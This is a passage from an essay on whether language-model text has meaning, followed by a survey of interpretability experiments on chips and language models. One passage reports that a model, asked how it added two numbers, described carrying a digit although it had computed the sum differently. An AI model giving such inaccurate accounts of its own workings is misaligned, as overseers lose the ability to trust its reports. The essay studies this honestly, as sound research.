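Searle thinks that any meaning a computer's symbols appear to have is in the minds of the people who program and use it. Wolfe Mays, a philosopher at Manchester, had taken a similar view in *Can Machines Think?*, his reply to Alan Turing's 1950 article on that question. He says that logic machines think "only by proxy", and that their output is a "meaningless array of marks" until someone interprets it. A second machine could program the first, but Mays argues that a human being must have programmed some machine in the series.

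Meaning of this kind is *borrowed*, like that of a smoke signal, which means what people use it to say. *Original* meaning doesn't depend on anyone else's, and at least some human thoughts must have it, because otherwise there would be no meaning to borrow. This is a problem for the view that thoughts are symbols in the brain, as the cards are symbols in the machine. Horst (1996), in *Symbols, Computation, and Intentionality*, argues that the notion of a symbol can't explain why mental states have meaning. If symbols mean what they do because people intend them to, explaining those intentions by further symbols would be circular.

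That is a good objection to treating brain states as symbols in the ordinary sense, but it doesn't show that every machine's meaning must be borrowed. Haugeland thinks original meaning must depend on a thing's structure and on how it is disposed to behave in its surroundings, unless we appeal to divine inspiration, and he sees no obvious reason why a machine couldn't have the right structure and dispositions. A book doesn't respond to objections, which is one reason we attribute its claims to the author. If a robot defended its opinions, and changed them when it met evidence against them, they would seem to be its own. Someone who still called the robot an empty shell would have to say what it lacked.

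Haugeland thought in 1981 that the sceptics' better argument was that such machines would never even seem to have human common sense. This is harder to maintain now that language models hold ordinary conversations, but those conversations don't settle whether the models' meaning is borrowed. The one-rule machine's meaning certainly is borrowed, because it prints the same cards whether or not Moby is a whale, and would do the same if its owner decided that ">" meant "and".

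### Lewis and Malcolm again

The one-rule machine is a better counterexample than the desk calculator to Lewis's claim that grounds play no part when non-rational causes fully explain a conclusion, at least if the presence of a ground can consist in the presence of a card. Without the card "P", its scanner finds no match and its arm doesn't print "Q". The Logic Theorist shows that such a process can also arrive at a proof nobody had planned.

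Lewis could still reply, as he could about the calculator, that somebody had to choose the rule. An engineer could just as easily have built a machine that makes the pupil's mistake and writes "P" when given "Q" and "P>Q". Evolution and learning may have shaped the human brain to follow logic without an engineer, but a machine that people designed can't show that they did.

Malcolm thought that a complete neural explanation would leave no room for purposes. The chess program seems to be a counterexample to this too, because we can explain its move both by voltages and by saying that it moved to save its queen. Goldman's reply applies, since the voltages would have been different if the pawn had not been attacking the queen. But Malcolm could say that the program doesn't want anything, and that its programmers wanted it to save the queen. Then the example shows only that a complete physical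 explanation of a machine is compatible with its makers' purposes, which is unsurprising, since the same is true of a hammer. A better counterexample would be a wholly physical system that plainly had purposes of its own. People are the obvious candidates, but Malcolm's argument is about whether people could be such systems.

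## Whether text written by a language model means anything

Suppose the teacher asks a language model for an example of a valid argument, and it prints the three sentences about Moby. We can ask four questions about this text:

1. Do the sentences have their ordinary English meaning?
2. Does the word "whale" refer to whales?
3. Does the model mean anything by the sentences?
4. Does the model understand them?

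Whether a text has meaning, whether the person producing it understands it, and whether that person means anything by it could have different answers. If a French boy who knows no English copies out English sentences to practise his handwriting, the sentences still have their ordinary meaning, but he doesn't understand them or mean anything by them. An actor who says "I am a whale" in a play understands the sentence but isn't claiming to be a whale.

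The first question also affects whether the model has produced a valid argument at all, since marks without meaning can't be true or false.

### The argument that the text is meaningless

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) answer no to the first question in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, and their reasons would also apply to the other three. Their argument has two premises.

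1. A sentence has a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces it has certain intentions.
2. Language models don't have intentions of the right kind.
3. So the sentences they produce have no literal meaning.

The case for the first premise begins with ambiguity. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment, so they assume she means that kind of bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would still call her statement false. If so, her intention determines which kind of bat she was talking about, even though her listeners had no reason to guess it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye find the same dependence on intentions in "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", where either woman could be wearing the glasses and either could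 own them. Similarly, "Malik is quite tall" is true of a five-year-old who is 130 cm tall if the speaker is comparing him with other five-year-olds, but not if with people in general.

They then extend the point to every word. Marks and sounds mean nothing by themselves, and the conventions that give them meaning vary from place to place. In British English "boot" can refer to part of a car, but in Canadian English it refers to footwear. They argue that to use a word with one of its possible meanings, a speaker must have beliefs about what it means and intend to communicate something with it. These beliefs and intentions can be implicit, so a child needn't think about conventions to speak. Sita's implicit intention consists in the fact that her thought about a flying mammal explains why she said "bat".

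They support the second premise by describing how a language model works. It first breaks text into *tokens*, which are often fragments of words, and represents each by a *vector*, a list of numbers. They say that "bat" gets the same vector whichever kind of bat the text is about. They doubt that anything in the network registers that its vectors stand for words, because engineers can train the same kind of network on images or brain scans. The model is trained to predict tokens, so if it has any implicit beliefs, they are about which tokens follow which. Because it chooses its tokens partly at random, it can give inconsistent answers to the same question, whereas the different sentences Sita might choose would all express the same belief.

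These points are not equally strong. The first is true only of the vectors the model starts with. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, a survey of the field, explain that the network revises each vector, layer by layer, using the surrounding words. So "bat" in a sentence about caves can end up with a different vector from "bat" in a sentence about cricket, and this difference can affect what the model prints next. That is at least the kind of internal difference that Hattiangadi and Schoubye look for in Sita. The point about brain scans seems to count against human brains too, since nerve cells use similar impulses for sights and sounds, and nothing in an impulse shows what it is about. The argument from training comes close to what Millière and Buckner call the "redescription fallacy", which is to infer that a model does nothing but predict tokens from the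 fact that its developers trained it to predict them. The inconsistent answers are more serious evidence, because it is hard to say what a model intends to communicate if it would just as readily have printed the opposite. But finding out how often this happens requires testing, and deciding whether models have intentions requires much more evidence than their design provides.

Even if models have no intentions, the first premise may be too strong. When a shop till shows 3.00, nobody intends to say that this particular basket costs £3.00, but the display means that, because the shopkeeper installed the till to show prices. So the intentions that meaning requires may belong to someone other than the producer of the marks. Developers intend people to read a model's output as English, which may be enough for the sentences about Moby. That intention doesn't settle which kind of bat a sentence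 is about, but the conversation might. Sita's case shows that a speaker's intention can overrule the interpretation natural for her audience, but not that this interpretation is wrong when no intention overrules it.

### Why meaningless text could be useful

Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that text written by a language model means nothing, so they have to explain why people learn so much from it. In their version of Putnam's example, an ant's trail happens to look like "A bat is stuck in the window". Someone who finds it will read it automatically, in effect pretending that an English speaker wrote it, and they call the meaning she gives it "ersatz". Suppose someone asks a model whether any mammals can fly and it prints, "Yes, a bat is a mammal and it has the ability to fly." On their view, there is no fact about whether "bat" here means the animal or the sports equipment. But we read it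 as the animal because that makes the sentence relevant to the question and likely to teach us something, while the other reading makes it obviously false.

This explains how we choose between readings, but not why one of them is so often true. We could not learn about mammals by reading ants' trails as sentences. The likely explanation is that the model's training text came from people who knew about bats and mostly wrote what they believed. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can accept this, since a barometer reading can be a reliable sign of rain without being a statement in any language. But the model's text is reliable only if we give its words the meanings those people gave them. The opposing view starts from this important difference between the model's text and the ant's trail.

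### Words with a history

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, apply externalism to the second question. In their example, Luke, who has never heard of Peano, reads in a short article that Peano proved in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete. He then texts a friend, "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." Luke has said something false about Peano, since Gödel proved this. As in Kripke's account of names, Luke's word refers to Peano even though his only substantial belief about Peano is wrong and fits Gödel instead. Mandelkern and Linzen explain that Luke belongs to a community of speakers whose use of the name goes back to Peano. Ants that happened to trace the same sentence would not refer to anyone, because they don't belong to such a community.

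One argument against meaning in a language model's text is that the model receives only strings of symbols, and the form of a symbol doesn't determine what it refers to. Opponents of this argument agree about form but point out that the strings have histories. The word "whale" in the training text goes back to people who had dealings with whales, whether or not the model can find that out. Similarly, someone can use a name from an article without being able to tell from the article whose name it is.

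They also imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber, where his only contact with the world is a screen that shows text and sends his replies. If Izzy learned to hold ordinary conversations and wrote something about Peano, most of us would say that he was referring to Peano. The example makes it hard to argue that being cut off from the world is enough to prevent a model from referring to things. But Izzy is a person and presumably has intentions, so the example doesn't show that a system without intentions could refer.

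Mandelkern and Linzen say the question is whether a model belongs to a community of speakers, which may require at least an implicit intention to use words as the community does. They leave open whether models have such intentions, but warn against demanding more of models than of children. They also set aside whether the model itself refers to anything, which is closer to the third question.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a speaker must intend to use a name to refer to what earlier speakers referred to. In an example they cite from Kripke, someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark isn't using it to refer to the emperor. The example shows that intending to use a name differently can break the link with earlier speakers, but it doesn't show that keeping the link requires an intention to keep it. According to Millière and Buckner, Koch argues that a model's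 design can take the place of this intention, because developers built the model to continue the patterns of its training text. Pepp argues that mechanical repetition is enough to pass on a word's reference, without any such intention.

New names are harder for this approach to explain. A model can draw a picture out of typed characters and give its parts names that nobody has used for them before, so it can't have inherited their reference. Lederman and Mahowald, who call this the "novel reference problem", suggest that we may credit a model with the necessary intentions if doing so best explains its behaviour. "Moby" may raise a similar problem if the model invented it for the teacher. Perhaps it would then refer to nothing, like a name in a story, but the history of "whale" would be unaffected.

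### Sources and copies

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, in *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), argue that theories of reference have focused too much on humans, and that reference doesn't require intentions. On their account, a system can use a word to denote the "dominant causal source" of the information it received in training. Most of the information about whales in the training text presumably comes, directly or indirectly, from whales, so "whale" denotes whales.

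Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out that millions of people are called Muhammad. If the most prominent one in the training text is a famous boxer, they object, then a model that tells another Muhammad his credit score will be referring to the boxer. This is a good objection to an account that considers only training. The obvious repair is to also consider where the information in the present conversation came from, such as a bank's record of this customer. They also object that an effect doesn't automatically represent its cause. This is harder to answer, because smoke is caused by fire but doesn't refer to it.

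On a more modest view, a model is like a photocopier. A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* means what the original means, although the photocopier has no intentions. Lederman and Mahowald argue that a model's text similarly gets its meaning from the human writing in its training data. This suggests that the answer to the first two questions is yes and the answer to the third is no, at least in ordinary cases. A photocopier doesn't assert anything about pesticides, just as the French boy doesn't assert anything about whales.

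Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that a photocopy has a meaning only because the machine preserves the text. A careless enough copy might mean nothing, and a photograph of an ant's trail means no more than the trail. They also imagine a community whose language has the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If everything else about the training text were the same, a model trained on it would end up with the same parameters and print the same sentences, so they conclude that its output isn't sensitive to whether anyone could understand it. But a process can preserve meaning without being sensitive to it, as a photocopier does. If the words of *Silent Spring* had meant something else, the photocopier would have made the same copy, and the copy would have had that other meaning.

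Their point about careless copies is stronger, because a model often prints sentences that nobody has written before. But new sentences can get their meaning from old words. Some children's books have pages cut into strips, so that a child can form the sentence "The whale drove the tractor". That sentence is meaningful but false, although no author composed it and nobody has asserted it. Its words keep their ordinary meanings, and English grammar combines them. If a model's sentences work in the same way, they can be true or false, and the argument about Moby can be valid, without the model having asserted anything.

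### The octopus and the dictionary

Much of the recent debate goes back to an example that Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published in 2020. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, send each other telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus that knows no English listens in and learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and answers both speakers itself. Bender and Koller argued that the octopus would eventually fail, for instance when asked how to build a coconut catapult, because it has never seen the things the words refer to.

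Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, point out that models often answer questions of this kind plausibly. In their version, the castaways might never notice the change, and the problem is whether the octopus's messages mean anything even so. Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between words and what someone intends to communicate, so their answer mainly concerns the third question. An externalist could agree that the octopus means nothing by "coconut" and still hold that the word refers to coconuts, because the octopus got the word from people who used it that way.

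Coelho Mollo and Millière ask how the vectors inside a language model could be about anything. They compare the problem to Stevan Harnad's example of someone who knows no language and tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every definition leads only to more unfamiliar symbols. Researchers often say that "grounding" is missing, but they use the word for several different things. Some mean links between words, or between words and sensory images, stored facts or another speaker's understanding. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that each of these connects one representation to another without explaining how any of them is about the world. The vectors would need what they call *referential grounding*, which connects a representation to the thing it represents.

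To show that adding sight and hearing wouldn't be enough, they imagine an implant that records everything a person sees, hears and does from birth. Engineers collect the recordings of millions of people and train a network to predict the next few seconds. This network would connect "coconut" with how coconuts look and feel, but, like a language model, it would have learned only from records of other people's dealings with the world. The example is a convincing argument that a camera alone wouldn't solve the problem, although the network would plainly have much more information about coconuts than a model trained only on text.

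### Whether training supplies the right history

In a later blog post under the same title, Coelho Mollo and Millière state two conditions for referential grounding. First, an internal state must carry information about something in the world. Second, evolution, learning or training must have selected the state because carrying this information helped the system succeed. The second condition, which comes from teleosemantics, is meant to explain how a state can be wrong.

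The first condition is fairly easy to meet. Suppose some state of the model is active when the text is about whales. What people write about whales depends partly on what whales are like, so the state carries indirect information about whales. People also learn about quarks and ancient cities from books, though they don't depend on other people's words for everything.

It is less clear that training on prediction meets the second condition. A state that tracks whales may survive because it helps the model predict "ocean", but it then succeeds by matching the text. If everyone who wrote about whales had believed they were fish, training would have favoured states that led the model to predict "fish". Millière and Buckner report Butlin's similar view that prediction doesn't seem suited to giving states the function of representing the world beyond language. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that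 prediction may sometimes be enough, most plausibly for a model that learns to predict legal moves in a board game. Which moves are legal depends on where the pieces are, so a state that tracks the board helps the model succeed. What people write about whales depends much less strictly on the facts about whales.

Their main argument therefore concerns later training, in which developers adjust a model to give helpful, harmless and accurate answers, often by using people's ratings. If a state survives this process because it makes answers more accurate, it survives partly because of how the world is. A state that first arose during training on prediction can still acquire a new function in later training, just as feathers that once kept an animal warm can later acquire the function of helping it fly.

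People give high ratings to answers they *believe* are accurate. A state in the model that tracked the raters' opinions would therefore earn ratings as high as one that tracked the facts wherever the raters were right, and higher ratings wherever they were wrong. This is similar to the problem of whether a frog's signal means food or something small, dark and moving. But children also learn words partly through adults' approval, and a girl who says "whale" and hears "No, that's a shark" doesn't end up with a word that means "whatever adults call a whale". One reason may be that the adults are themselves responding to whales and sharks. Raters who check their facts connect the model's words to the world in a similar way, though less directly and less reliably.

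Automated ratings could be better or worse in this respect. If one model rates another, the connection with whales depends on how developers trained the rating model, so the same question arises about that model. If a program checks whether the answer to 68 + 57 is 125, the score doesn't depend on a rater's opinion. Training of this kind seems to select for correct answers, but it is much easier to arrange for sums than for claims about whales.

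Coelho Mollo and Millière do not claim that a model with grounded states has a mind or understands language. One reader of their post objected that engineers also tune the internal states of simple controllers to guide successful behaviour. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, the bent strip in a thermostat may well represent the temperature of the room, but this is not very surprising if representing something doesn't require understanding it. They also suggest that a model's states may track features of the world that don't match any human concept. The printed word "whale" could then refer to whales while the state that produced it represented something else.

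Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but argues that the problem remains unsolved. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) focuses on how referential grounding relates to the links between words.

### Meaning from the inside

Another approach, conceptual role semantics, holds that a word gets its meaning from its part in reasoning, so a model's words could get their meaning from relations among the model's own states. Piantadosi and Hill use this view to defend language models, and observe that "perpetual motion machine" is meaningful although there are no such machines to refer to. The approach is most plausible for logical words. If a model reliably goes from "All A are B" and "x is A" to "x is B", but not from "x is B" to "x is A", that seems to be some reason to say its "all" means *all*.

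Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that an electrical circuit can have the same structure as "and" without being about anything. A pattern of inference gives "and" its meaning only if the sentences it joins already mean something. The same problem arose with the machine that printed cards, whose rule was equally reliable whether ">" meant "if … then" or "and". A language model uses its words in many more ways, which rules out more interpretations, but Twin Earth suggests that no set of internal relations could distinguish H₂O from XYZ.

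*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) makes the bolder claim that the right arrangement of operations is enough for meaning wherever we can specify what counts as a correct output. A system "knows" such a subject if it could produce unlimited correct outputs with a fixed, finite mechanism. By this standard, a program for addition knows how to add, but an adding circuit doesn't, because it needs more parts for longer numbers. The definition separates general methods from memorised answers, but it assumes that something else has settled which outputs are correct, as the 8-bit adder's use in a till or on a turntable settled whether 44 was correct.

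### Which facts would settle the matter

Millière and Buckner conclude that both the debate and the evidence relevant to it depend on which theory we accept about what gives words and thoughts their meanings.

| What meaning depends on | Facts that would settle the matter | Could a mechanical description of the model alone settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| The producer's intentions | The model's internal workings, and the conventions of English speakers | It might show that the model lacks the intentions, but not what its words conventionally mean |
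| A link to a community of speakers | The history of the words, and whether the model counts as a member | No |
| The source of the information | Where the training text came from | No |
| Copying that preserves meaning | What the training text meant, and how the model transforms it | No, though it would describe the transformation |
| Selection in training | The model's internal states, and why training kept them | No, though it would identify the states |
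| Conceptual role | The relations among the model's internal states | Yes, if those relations are enough to rule out other interpretations |

Whether the model understands what it writes is a separate question from which of these theories is right. If understanding means being able to explain the argument about Moby and apply it to new cases, the relevant evidence is tests of the model's behaviour and internal workings. If understanding requires consciousness, none of the six kinds of fact is obviously enough. Millière and Buckner report an emerging consensus that current models are unlikely to be conscious.

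Theories that appeal to history disagree most clearly with the others about cases like Swampman. Suppose a random-number generator happens to fill a file with exactly the numbers of a trained language model. Given the same question and the same random choices, the two models would print the same sentences about Moby, and a description of the chips would be the same for both. If conceptual role is enough for meaning, both texts mean the same thing, but if selection in training is essential, only the trained model has states that represent whales. An ordinary copy of the trained model would have them too, because engineers copy a file for what the original can do. The accidental file has no such connection with the training text or the people who wrote it, but, as with Swampman, this is still a difference in physical history.

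## What experiments inside working systems have explained

Engineers can save every number that a language model computes while it answers a question, and some neuroscientists hope to record every cell of a brain one day. The easiest way to test whether such a record would tell us how the system does what it does is to try it on a machine that engineers already understand, because we can then check the answer.

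### A computer chip studied like a brain

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) ran this test on the MOS 6502, the processor in early home computers such as the Apple I. An earlier team had photographed the chip through a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors, which act as tiny switches, are connected. A simulation based on this map gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, and is accurate enough to run video games. Jonas and Kording simulated ten seconds each of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, with nobody playing because the simulation was too slow. They then analysed the results with methods that neuroscientists commonly use on brains.

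Computing students learn that a chip like this fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out. For example, it may send two numbers from its registers, which are small storage locations, to a circuit that adds them. The adder consists of logic gates, and the gates consist of transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to see whether their methods would produce this kind of explanation.

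In one method, Jonas and Kording disabled the transistors one at a time by forcing each to stay on, then checked whether each game still drew its first picture. Neurologists similarly learn from patients with damage to one part of the brain.

| Effect of disabling the transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games start | 1,565 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
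| All three games fail | 1,560 |

(The numbers add up to one more than 3,510, presumably because of a slip.)

A finding that some of the 186 are Donkey Kong transistors would be "grossly misleading", according to Jonas and Kording, because each transistor does only a small part of some simple job, such as adding. Suppose one transistor helps an adder carry from the fourth column to the fifth. If Donkey Kong needs that carry before its first picture and the other two games don't, disabling the transistor will stop only Donkey Kong. Woodward's account of causation correctly counts the transistor's working properly as a cause of the game's starting, but this is a poor explanation because it leaves out the carrying.

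The other methods did little better. How often some transistors switched varied with the brightness of the last pixel drawn, but the five that Jonas and Kording give as examples have no direct connection with brightness. Average activity in different regions of the chip showed rhythms like those of a brain, but these were by-products of the computation. A statistical test for influence between regions correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, another small store, but in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. When Jonas and Kording reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns, some matched the chip's clock and the signal for reading and writing memory, neither of which reveals much about what the chip computes.

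So these methods didn't find the chip's adders and registers, even with a nearly complete record of the chip and laws that predicted everything it did. This doesn't show that the physical facts leave the chip's organisation open. Jonas and Kording think they could have searched for adders if they had known that such chips have them, and that experiments in which they controlled the chip's instructions would have been more informative. They also warn against generalising too quickly from processors to brains. Their result is good evidence that a description can be enough to predict what a system does without explaining it, at least by the methods they tried. Their standard for a satisfying account is also stated in words such as "adder" and "register", which describe what parts do for the whole system.

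### Finding the parts of a language model

A language model is harder to study than the chip because nobody designed its internal parts. Developers choose a general layout and a training procedure, and training sets the model's numerical parameters. A single artificial neuron typically responds to many unrelated things, so researchers in mechanistic interpretability look instead for *features*, patterns of activity across many neurons that tend to occur when the text concerns a particular thing.

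Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain the leading hypothesis, which is that each feature is a direction in the space of possible neuron activities. Imagine a layer of only two neurons. If their activities are (3, 4) and the direction for whales is (0.6, 0.8), the strength of the whale feature is

0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.

Activities of (4, −3) would give it a strength of 0. But if another feature, for tractors, has the direction (1, 0), the first pair of activities gives that feature a strength of 3, even if the text doesn't mention tractors. With thousands of neurons, the directions can be much closer to perpendicular, so a model can store more features than it has neurons and still have little interference of this kind. Researchers call this *superposition*.

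To separate the features, researchers often train a second network called a *sparse autoencoder*. It has many more units than the layer it describes, and it is trained to describe the layer's activity accurately using only a few of them at once. Researchers then label each unit by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. In 2024 a team at the AI company Anthropic found a unit in one of its Claude models that responded to descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, and to pictures of it. The unit responded most strongly only to that bridge, which was evidence against the broader labels "bridge" and "landmark". When the team amplified the unit's activity, the model brought every conversation round to the bridge, and named it as the highest-calorie food at McDonald's. Beckmann and Queloz note that researchers still debate how reliably sparse autoencoders find a model's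 genuine features.

Finding features doesn't show how a model gets from one to another. *Circuit Tracing* introduced a method for tracing these steps, and its companion paper from Anthropic, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. The companion paper's procedure is roughly as follows.

1. They train a *replacement model*, which copies the original as closely as it can but uses 30 million features in place of most of its neurons.
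2. For a single piece of text, they calculate how strongly each active feature influences later features and the next word.
3. They discard the weak influences and group features with related labels. The result is an *attribution graph*.
4. They return to the original model, suppress or add a group of features, and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

The last step matters most, because the replacement model is only an approximation and may produce the same word through a different process than the original model. The method also takes as given which earlier words the original model uses at each point, so it can't explain why the model uses those words.

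### From Dallas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have memorised a similar sentence, or first worked out that Dallas is in Texas. In the attribution graph, features labelled "Dallas" activate features labelled "Texas", which combine with features for capitals to activate features that promote the word "Austin".

The experiments on the original model supported this. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened and the model output the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, it output something that wasn't a capital. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar sentence about Oakland, it output "Sacramento".

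The graph also contained a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model was partly reasoning through the two steps and partly remembering the answer through a shortcut.

*ADAG* (2026) reports experiments on a similar question in a different model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using automatically generated descriptions of its features. Interfering with a group labelled "Dallas Texas" left "Austin" with a probability of 52.7% and "Oklahoma" with 22.1%. Interfering with another group, labelled "capital city first token", made the model answer "Texas" with a probability of 93.4%. Interfering with several other groups had hardly any effect, leaving "Austin" at about 96.5%. Finding a related structure in a second model is encouraging, though a question about Dallas is a very small sample of what either model can do.

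These results bear on Lewis's worry about inference. The flustered pupil would have accepted any sentence, but replacing Texas with California in the model changes the answer to the correct one for California. This is only part of what people mean by "seeing that it follows", but it is a good reason to say that the intermediate step affects the answer because of which state it represents, or at least in a way consistent with that.

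### A rhyme chosen before the line

Claude 3.5 Haiku writes one token at a time, but it can identify possible rhymes for a couplet before it starts the second line. Lindsey and colleagues gave it a first line that ended in "grab it", and it completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, and that the "rabbit" features also influenced the model's choice of the word "like".

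When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. In a random sample of 25 poems, they added features for "rabbit" or "green" there, and the model ended its line with the added word 70% of the time. The same interventions at other points in the text didn't change the ending. But they found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their tools missed the plan.

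It seems correct to give a teleological explanation of "like": the model printed it in order to reach "rabbit". The "rabbit" features were active before the model printed "like", so they can play much the same part as the gardener's thought of a living plant in Ducasse's example. The case also resembles that of Amelie, who had two reasons for going to Chicago and acted on one of them. Both rhymes were available, and the experiment gives a causal reason for saying that the line led up to "rabbit". But this is a purpose only in a thin sense, since a thermostat's setting also guides what it does, and nothing in these experiments shows that the model cares how the poem ends.

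### Two accounts of one sum

In the third experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly added 36 and 59 to get 95. The attribution graph showed two calculations running side by side. One estimated that the sum was near 92, and the other used the last digits and something like a memorised table to determine that it ended in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. Most people learn a different method at school, which is to add the 6 and the 9, write 5, carry 1 and then add the tens.

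When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got the answer, it described carrying the 1. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, whereas it learned to add by a separate process that nobody had described to it. Its explanation would be a good answer to "How can one work out 36 + 59?" but is a false one to "How did you?" In the terms we used for the teacher's argument, it gave good grounds for the answer without describing what had caused it. (Whether models' stated reasoning is accurate more generally needs other experiments.)

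The same table-like feature helped the model in texts that don't look like sums. One was a list of academic references with an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began, gives the year of publication, 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9, the model printed 1998. So the feature is more than a memory of particular sums the model has seen written out.

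These three cases are among the successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the texts they tried, and they say even the successful accounts cover only a small fraction of what the model was doing. They could record every number in the model, so no data was missing. As with the chip, the hard part was finding a true description that people could follow.

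### Rules that ignore the subject matter

Addition is a formal procedure because it works the same way whatever is being counted. Researchers have found other formal procedures in networks, and the simplest is a mechanism called an *induction head*. If a text contains "Michael Jordan" and later "Michael", the mechanism finds what followed the first "Michael" and makes the network more likely to predict it again. First, an earlier part of the network marks each token with the token before it. Then a later part finds a mark that matches the current token. The mechanism works equally well on meaningless strings, so it responds only to form, like the machine that printed cards.

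Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a more impressive example in 2023. They trained a small network on addition modulo 113, in which 55 + 71 = 126 becomes 13. At first the network memorised the sums it was given and did badly on others. After about 10,000 passes through the training examples, it began to get nearly all the others right as well. The team found that it had learned to treat each number as a turn around a circle. Beckmann and Queloz explain the method in detail, and in simplified form the network gives each possible answer c to the sum a + b the score

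score(c) = the sum, over several values of k, of cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113).

For 55 + 71 and c = 13, a + b − c is 113. Every term is the cosine of a whole number of turns, which is 1, the highest value a cosine can have. If k were always 1, the wrong answer 14 would score about 0.998, which is hard to tell apart from 1. But a term with k = 40, for example, gives 14 a score of about −0.61. The network used five values of k, and together they left only one answer with a high score.

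Kripke's sceptic pointed out that different functions can fit all of a person's past answers. Likewise, a network that has memorised its examples and one that has learned the circle method give the same answers on those examples. Nanda and colleagues could tell the methods apart by disabling the parts responsible for one and seeing how well the network did with the other. This evidence goes beyond a list of answers, and it counts against the idea that mechanism never favours one function over another. The sceptic could still ask why it would be a mistake for the network to print 14 one day, and to answer that we have to mention what Nanda's team trained it to do.

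According to Beckmann and Queloz, researchers including Geonhee Kim and Marco Valentino found a mechanism in language models that correctly processes the logical structure of *syllogisms*, arguments like the teacher's about Moby. They also found that other mechanisms, which respond to how plausible the sentences are, can override it. A model is therefore less likely to accept "All apples are vegetations. All vegetations are institutions. Some apples are institutions" than a parallel argument concluding that all apples are fruits. This pair isn't an ideal illustration, because the arguments also differ in form. The first concludes only that *some* apples are institutions, and most modern logicians would count it as valid only if we add that there are apples.

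Still, the finding helps with the question of how grounds are connected with the actual occurrence of a belief, which Anscombe thought nobody had answered. A model could accept the conclusion that apples are fruits because it follows from the premises or because it sounds true, and the output would be the same. If researchers suppressed the formal mechanism and the model still accepted the conclusion, that would suggest that plausibility was enough. A purely mechanical experiment can therefore help show whether a model accepted a valid argument because it was valid, provided we already know which mechanism tracks validity. We need logic as well as a record of the network to know that.

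### Representations a model can put into words

The misdescribed sum raises the question of which internal states a model can report. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) examines this question mainly in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The title refers to the neuroscience theory that we can report and reason with information when it enters a shared "workspace" that many parts of the brain can access.

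Their method measures which words an internal state would tend to make the model print, now or later. Let h be the list of numbers at some layer and h_final the list at the last layer. They calculate how much a small change in h changes h_final, and average the result over a thousand texts:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h.

Applying J to a state h, and then applying the model's usual step from its last layer to words, gives each word a score. The averaging is meant to pick out the words the model is generally ready to output, rather than those it is about to output in one particular text.

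In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying out a sentence about an old painting. When the model was partway through the word "crookedly", "orange" was the highest-scoring word across several layers. When they told it to evaluate 3² − 2 during the same task, "nine" appeared at earlier layers and "seven" at later ones. Neither number appeared in the model's output.

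In another experiment, the researchers asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and then name it. When they replaced "Soccer" with "Rugby" inside the model before it answered, its answer changed to rugby. They acknowledge that it isn't surprising that the method can change the model's words, since they defined it by its effects on words. A more demanding test split the model's representation of a concept into the part that the method identifies and the rest. The identified part accounted for only 6–7% of the variation in the representation.

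| What they exchanged | How often the new word reached the model's top five answers |
|---|---|
| The states their method assigns to the words themselves | 88% |
| The reportable part of a concept's representation | 59% |
| The rest of its representation | 5% |

Most of what the model represents about a concept seems to have little direct effect on whether it can name that concept. The model can also use information without having the word for it ready. When it continued a story in the past tense, it chose suitable words, but "past" wasn't among the high-scoring words for the story. "Past" did appear when Gurnee and colleagues asked the model when the story took place. This might help explain how a model can add by one method and describe another, if the method it uses never reaches the part it can report. But this is only a suggestion, because the finding comes from a different model than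 the one that misdescribed how it added.

Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* collects invited responses from outside experts. One is *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* by Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two of the neuroscientists who developed global workspace theory. Their questions led to some changes in the research before publication. Gurnee and colleagues claim only that some of the model's states have functions like those of the workspace, and they take no position on whether the model experiences anything.

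### Whether the labels are shorthand

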